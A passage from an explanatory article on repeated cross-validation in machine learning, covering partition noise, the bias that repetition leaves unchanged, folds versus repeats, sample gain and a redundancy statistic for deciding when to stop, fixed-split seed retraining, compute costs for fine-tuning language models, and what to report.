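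|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.700 | 1.58 |
| 2 | 0.528 | 1.51 |
| 4 | 0.367 | 1.47 |
| 10 | 0.233 | 1.44 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 1.42 |

A second run halves the internal variance, and each further run helps less. Even unlimited repetition reduces the total standard deviation by only a tenth. Labelling about 200 more reviews and running cross-validation once would give roughly the same precision.

The measured spreads are a little larger than the formula implies (0.700/√10 is 0.221). The formula holds for a fixed learning algorithm, but Moss and colleagues averaged each of 50 settings' scores over the J partitions and recorded the best average. The best of many noisy scores varies less than a single score, and this effect weakens as averaging removes the noise, which probably explains the small excess.

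Repeating cross-validation helps even less with a stable learner. Removing all partition noise would reduce the total standard deviation by only 0.2% for the mean predictor with 100 observations and ten folds. For one-nearest-neighbour regression in the experiment with 25 observations, the reduction would be about 8%, and it would persist in larger datasets.

Repeating cross-validation does not change its bias. Every five-fold run on 1,000 reviews trains its models on 800, so averaging a hundred runs gives a precise estimate of how well the algorithm performs when trained on 800 reviews, not 1,000.

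### A tighter score is not always a truer one

Vanwinckelen and Blockeel argue that repeating cross-validation makes a score look more accurate than it is. As the number of runs grows, the average score approaches the mean over all partitions of one dataset. That mean may differ from the accuracy of the model trained on the whole dataset. It may also differ from the average accuracy of models trained on other datasets, whether those are the size of the whole dataset or of the training set in each fold.

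They tested this on nine public datasets with between 3,196 and 48,842 observations, treating each as a whole population. They drew a sample of 200 or 1,000 observations from each and trained the decision-tree learner C4.5 and naive Bayes on it. They measured the true accuracy of each model on the rest of the population. Then they estimated the same accuracy from the sample alone, using 1, 10 and 30 runs of ten-fold cross-validation, and put a 95% confidence interval around each estimate.

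The table summarises the 18 combinations of dataset and learner at each sample size.

| Sample size | Runs | Intervals that contain the true accuracy | Average distance from the true accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 14 of 18 | 3.56 |
| 200 | 10 | 5 of 18 | 2.91 |
| 200 | 30 | 2 of 18 | 2.91 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 15 of 18 | 1.27 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 6 of 18 | 1.13 |
| 1,000 | 30 | 5 of 18 | 1.15 |

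The intervals fail because their widths match a binomial formula that counts every test as a new observation, so 30 runs on 200 observations count as 6,000 separate observations. For C4.5 on census data, the interval shrank from 6.2 to 1.1 points either side of the estimate, while the estimate stayed about four points below the true accuracy.

Repeating cross-validation improved the estimates slightly. Ten runs brought them 18% closer to the true accuracy with 200 observations and 11% closer with 1,000, and another twenty runs gave no further improvement. Bias contributed to the remaining error. In 21 of the 29 cases where the 30-run interval missed the true accuracy, the interval was too low, as expected when cross-validation trains on only 90% of the sample.

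Vanwinckelen and Blockeel conclude that reducing the variance is in many cases "essentially a waste of computational resources". Their evidence supports this for runs beyond the first few, when the goal is to estimate how well one trained model will perform. They add that reviewers sometimes insist on repeated cross-validation with confidence intervals, which encourages the misreading.

Repeating cross-validation helps more with comparing models than with estimating one model's score, because two models scored on the same dataset share much of the sampling noise and often have a similar bias. For the half-point gap between two models whose scores each have a spread of 0.7 points, a researcher needs about fifteen runs per model with separate partitions to reduce the chance of reversing their order on that dataset to 2.5%, or about three if the models share partitions and their scores have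 a correlation of 0.8. The ranking in the population is still uncertain, because repetition doesn't remove the remaining sampling noise.

The benefit can be much larger when the models disagree mainly because of the randomness of individual fits. Eve and colleagues simulated three versions of ExtraTrees, with 2, 20 and 200 trees. More trees always lower the error, so the true order is known. They measured how large a dataset had to be for random train-test splits to recover the full order 95% of the time. Averaging ten splits instead of one reduced the required size by a factor of 11, and averaging 200 reduced it by a factor of 131. The data were simulated without noise, so this is a favourable case.

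Ranking models correctly is also easier than showing that the difference between them is statistically significant. In their tissue-image experiments with 400 or 640 training images, the average of 20 splits ranked WideResNet101 below both other networks in every run. The corrected t-test on the same 20 splits detected the difference in only 10% to 32% of runs. Adding splits cannot fix this, because the corrected t levels off.

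Repetition also makes results easier to reproduce. The average of ten runs barely depends on how the data were partitioned, so another group can check it without the original fold assignments. Fixing the random seed gives everyone the same number, but that number still depends on an arbitrary partition.

### More folds or more repetitions?

Twenty model fits are enough for one run of 20-fold cross-validation, two runs of ten-fold or four of five-fold. Moss and colleagues found the least internal variability with the fewest folds and the most repetitions, but the mean-predictor formula gives the opposite order. The relative columns in the table show each standard deviation divided by that of the 20-fold run.

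| Design | Film-review forest: standard deviation (points) | Relative | Mean predictor: variance (× σ⁴/n²) | Relative standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One 20-fold run | 0.483 | 1.00 | 0.44 | 1.00 |
| Two ten-fold runs | 0.400 | 0.83 | 0.50 | 1.06 |
| Four five-fold runs | 0.367 | 0.76 | 0.63 | 1.19 |

Moss and colleagues used 1,000 partitions for each design, so their standard deviations are accurate to about 2% and the ranking of the designs is not due to chance. The share of word features that tuning selected was also most stable with four five-fold runs.

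O'Connell and Speiser prove that, for a fixed number of fits, one run with as many folds as possible has the smallest variance, up to terms that vanish faster than 1/n². Besides the conditions behind the 1/n² rate, the proof requires the following:

- The sampling variance must not rise with the size of the training set.
- The covariance between the two kinds of pair effect (training for each other and training together) must not be positive.

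The mean predictor satisfies the covariance condition because two effects have opposite signs. Training on an unusually high value lowers the loss on another high value, but training on two high values pulls the mean too far and raises the expected loss. For learners whose covariance is positive, fewer folds can be better. O'Connell and Speiser expect both conditions to hold in typical settings, but nobody has checked them for the film-review forest.

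Seed noise is a more likely explanation. In the theorem, the seeds are fixed or averaged over, but the forest draws new random samples for every fit. If these draws change individual predictions independently, seed noise adds the same variance to a complete run whatever the number of folds, because each run tests all 1,000 reviews once. Averaging four five-fold runs then divides this variance by four, while a single 20-fold run does not reduce it.

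The measured spreads fit this account. The variance of a single run is 0.49, 0.30 and 0.23 squared points with 5, 10 and 20 folds. If the forest behaved like the mean predictor, the variance would fall almost sixfold between 5 and 20 folds, but it only halves. A constant 0.18 plus a term proportional to the mean predictor's variance reproduces all three values to within 0.01. The seed would contribute a variance of 0.18 if it decided about 70 of the 1,000 predictions by a coin toss. However, three values are too few to establish a formula with two free constants, and a forest that reacts erratically to small changes in its training data would produce the same pattern even without seed noise.

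The two results also differ in loss and tuning. The forest's accuracy jumps whenever a prediction crosses the threshold between positive and negative, whereas squared error changes smoothly. The theorem covers losses that jump, but its conditions on the size of joint effects are harder to satisfy for them. Moss and colleagues recorded the best of 50 scores, and the theorem applies to that score only if the search is treated as part of the learning algorithm and rerun within every training set.

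Twenty fits do not always take the same time. Each model trains on 95% of the data in 20-fold cross-validation and on 80% in five-fold, so one 20-fold run takes 19% longer than four repeats of five-fold if training time is proportional to the amount of data, and 41% longer if it grows with the square. Using more folds lowers the bias, but Moss and colleagues accept the higher bias of fewer folds because a bias that is similar for every setting does not affect which one is selected.

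Even under O'Connell and Speiser's theory, fewer folds can be better for AUC. Part of the noise comes from case-control pairs that never share a fold, and the variance of that part is proportional to (K−1)/J for J repeats of K-fold cross-validation. That ratio is 19 for one 20-fold run, 4.5 for two ten-fold runs and 1 for four five-fold runs. When this term dominates, repeated five-fold cross-validation is the better use of twenty fits.

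Choosing between more folds and more runs makes little difference for estimating one model's accuracy. On the film reviews, the total standard deviation would be 1.50 points with one 20-fold run and 1.47 with four five-fold runs. The choice matters more for tuning and close comparisons, where partition noise makes up a larger share of the total. For a learner with random training, several runs of five or ten folds are safer. For a deterministic, stable learner and a loss averaged over observations, more folds reduce both bias and noise.

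### How much is another split worth?

Eve and colleagues express the benefit of repetition as a sample gain: how many times larger the test set of a single split would have to be to match the precision of several splits. They measure it as follows:

1. Draw a dataset, hold out a random 20% for testing, train a model on the rest and score it on the test part.
2. Score the same fitted model on a very large separate set, and subtract. The result is the error that comes from having a small test part.
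3. Repeat for S random splits of the dataset and average the errors.
4. Do all this for many datasets and compute the variance of the average error.
5. Find the size of test set at which a single split has the same variance, and divide it by the actual size of the test part.

The subtraction removes differences in quality between the fitted models, so the gain applies only to testing noise. A gain of five therefore does not mean the score's total variance falls by a factor of five.

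The table gives gains for simulated regression data with 1,000 training observations and 250 test observations per split. Each figure comes from 1,000 datasets.

| Algorithm | 5 splits | 20 splits | 200 splits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression | 2.7 | 4.1 | 4.8 |
| ExtraTrees (200 trees) | 3.0 | 4.3 | 4.9 |
| Neural network (32 hidden units) | 3.3 | 6.8 | 9.9 |
| Ridge regression on random features | 3.6 | 8.6 | 14.8 |

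Ridge regression levels off near five because the models fitted on different splits are nearly identical. Two hundred splits test each of the 1,250 observations about 40 times, but the models make nearly the same error on it each time, so the repeated tests count as about one. That leaves about 1,250 effective tests, five times the 250 in a single split. One run of five-fold cross-validation also tests every observation once and needs only five fits, so the other 195 fits add almost nothing for this learner.

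The gain can exceed five for the neural network and the random features because their models make different errors on the same observation. More fits average those errors out, so the gain keeps rising after every observation has been in a test set.

On real data, the gain after 20 splits ranged from 6.1 for Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, to 11.1 for XLM-RoBERTa, both fine-tuned on 1,000 Yelp reviews. WideResNet101 also reached 11.1 on 400 tissue images. Each gain was estimated from 50 datasets and is imprecise, with a 95% interval of 7.9 to 16.7 for both estimates of 11.1. Eve and colleagues estimate that with 50 datasets such intervals contain the true gain only about 90% of the time and that the estimated gains tend to be a few percent too high.

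These gains are measured against a single random split, so they are larger than the benefit of repeating a complete K-fold run. In one experiment on 300 tissue images, going from one five-fold run to four barely changed the gain for DenseNet121 (6.3 to 6.6) but clearly raised it for the other two networks (3.9 to 7.1 and 5.0 to 8.5), although the intervals are wide.

Extra splits help least when labels are very scarce. With 5 to 10 training observations, the gain after 20 splits was only 2.2 to 4.0, because each observation tested in one split strongly influences the models in the other splits. Tuning inside each split can increase the gain. A grid search raised the neural network's gain from 6.8 to 14.2 because it chose different settings in different splits, so the models shared fewer errors. For ExtraTrees, the search chose nearly the same settings every time, and the gain stayed at about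 four.

### When to stop

Measuring the sample gain requires far more labelled data than most researchers have. Eve and colleagues therefore propose a statistic called the redundancy, which uses only the first few splits:

1. Run three random splits, or five for a more reliable value.
2. For each pair of splits, take the observations that both of them tested. With 1,250 observations and test parts of 250, there are about 50.
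3. Measure how strongly the two models' losses on those observations correlate, and average over the pairs.
4. Multiply the correlation by the share of the data in each test part.

If ω is the redundancy, the gain from S splits is roughly

gain ≈ S / (1 + (S − 1) × ω).

With a test share of 20%, ω is at most 0.2, which it reaches when the models make identical errors. At that value, the gain is 4.2 after 20 splits and cannot exceed 5. When ω is 0.05, the gain is 10.3 after 20 splits and can approach 20 with more. The formula leaves out how an observation tested in one split affects the models trained in other splits, so it overstates the gain in very small datasets.

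The researchers tested the statistic on 243 simulated combinations of data and algorithm, with 50 runs of each. Of the third of runs with the highest redundancy after three splits, none came from a combination whose gain reached 8 at 20 splits. Of the third with the lowest redundancy, 34% came from combinations with a gain of at least 7. A high value is therefore a good reason to stop, but a low value means only that more splits may be worthwhile. On the tissue images, the statistic had a rank correlation of −0.90 with the measured gain across 36 combinations of network, dataset size and metric.

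The redundancy requires a loss for each observation, so it does not apply to AUC. It also requires at least about 20 labelled training observations. It applies to random splits but not to folds of the same K-fold run, because no two of those folds share a test observation.

The same reasoning applies to repeated K-fold cross-validation if the researcher compares complete runs. If an observation's losses in two runs have correlation r, averaging J runs multiplies the variance from testing by roughly r + (1 − r)/J. When r is 0.9, a second run removes 5% of that variance and unlimited runs remove 10%. When r is 0.3, a second run removes 35% and unlimited runs remove 70%.

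### Retraining on one fixed split

Many deep-learning studies keep one train-test split and retrain the model with several random seeds. This does not repeat the full experiment, because every run uses the same test observations. If that test set happens to be easy, all the scores are too high by a similar amount, and researchers cannot detect this by adding seeds.

Eve and colleagues compared the two approaches on simulated data with 100 training observations, using 20 fits per approach. The table gives the sample gain of each.

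| Algorithm | 20 seeds on one split | 20 random splits |
|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression | 1.0 | 3.9 |
| ExtraTrees | 1.0 | 3.8 |
| Neural network | 2.1 | 6.7 |
| Ridge regression on random features | 2.3 | 9.3 |

Ridge regression is deterministic, so 20 fits on one split all give the same answer. Retraining on one split with new seeds helps the neural network because the random state causes 55% of its testing noise. Even unlimited seeds would leave the other 45%, so the noise could fall by a factor of at most 1/0.45, or 2.2. New splits reduce both parts because each split also gets a new seed. With the same number of fits, new splits reduced the standard deviation by a factor of 1.7 to 2.0 for every algorithm.

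Retraining on a fixed split is still useful for measuring how much a network's result depends on its random seed. Separating seed noise from the effect of the split requires some runs on a fixed split and some on different splits.

### What repetition costs for large models

Running K-fold cross-validation J times requires J × K fits, and whether that is practical depends on the model. The largest model that Eve and colleagues fine-tuned was Qwen3-0.6B, which has 0.6 billion parameters. Fitting it 1,000 times on 1,000 reviews each, and testing each split, took nine hours on Nvidia H100 chips, or about half a minute per fit. At that rate, 20 splits take about 11 minutes. Measuring the sample gain took another 503 hours because every model had to score 600,000 reviews, but an ordinary benchmark does not need that step.

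The table gives rough estimates for larger models on the same task, assuming that the time per fit grows in proportion to the number of parameters.

| Parameters | One fit | One ten-fold run | Ten runs of ten folds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.5 minutes | 5 minutes | 0.9 hours |
| 7 billion | 6 minutes | 1 hour | 11 hours |
| 70 billion | 1 hour | 11 hours | 105 hours |

The figures are hours on a single chip. A 70-billion-parameter model would need several chips at once, and communication between them would add to the total. Longer texts, more training data and a search over settings would multiply it. For example, tuning 20 settings inside each fold would raise 105 hours to thousands. The estimate covers only fine-tuning, because all folds start from the same pretrained weights.

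At this scale, repeated cross-validation is practical for a small fine-tuning study even with a model of several billion parameters. When each fit takes more compute, a researcher can start with one five-fold run per model on a shared partition and add runs only for pairs with close scores. Two or three extra runs will show whether the order of a pair changes from one partition to the next.

### What to report

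A plus-minus figure after an accuracy can be any of at least four quantities. The table gives their approximate sizes for the film-review forest with five folds.

| Spread | Standard deviation (points) | What it describes | Effect of more runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between the folds of one run | 3.2 | How scores vary between groups of 200 reviews | None |
| Between complete runs | 0.70 | Internal variability | None |
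| Between complete runs, divided by √10 | 0.22 | Uncertainty about the average over all partitions, after ten runs | Shrinks |
| Between samples of 1,000 reviews | 1.4 | Sampling variance | None |

The 0.22 figure is the most likely to mislead, because it looks like a standard error for the model's accuracy. O'Connell and Speiser point out that the spread of repeated runs measures only the noise from splitting the data. A clear report would give the average accuracy over ten runs, the spread of 0.70 between partitions, and a separate estimate of about 1.4 for the uncertainty from the data.

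Readers also need to know the number of folds and runs, whether the folds were stratified or kept each person's records together, and whether tuning took place within each training set. If training involves randomness, the report should state whether the seeds changed along with the partitions.

For a comparison, the most useful numbers are the average difference between the two models on shared partitions and the spread of that difference between runs. The share of runs each model won and any failed fits are also worth reporting, because an average can hide both. Publishing the fold assignments takes little effort and lets other researchers score a new model on the same partitions.
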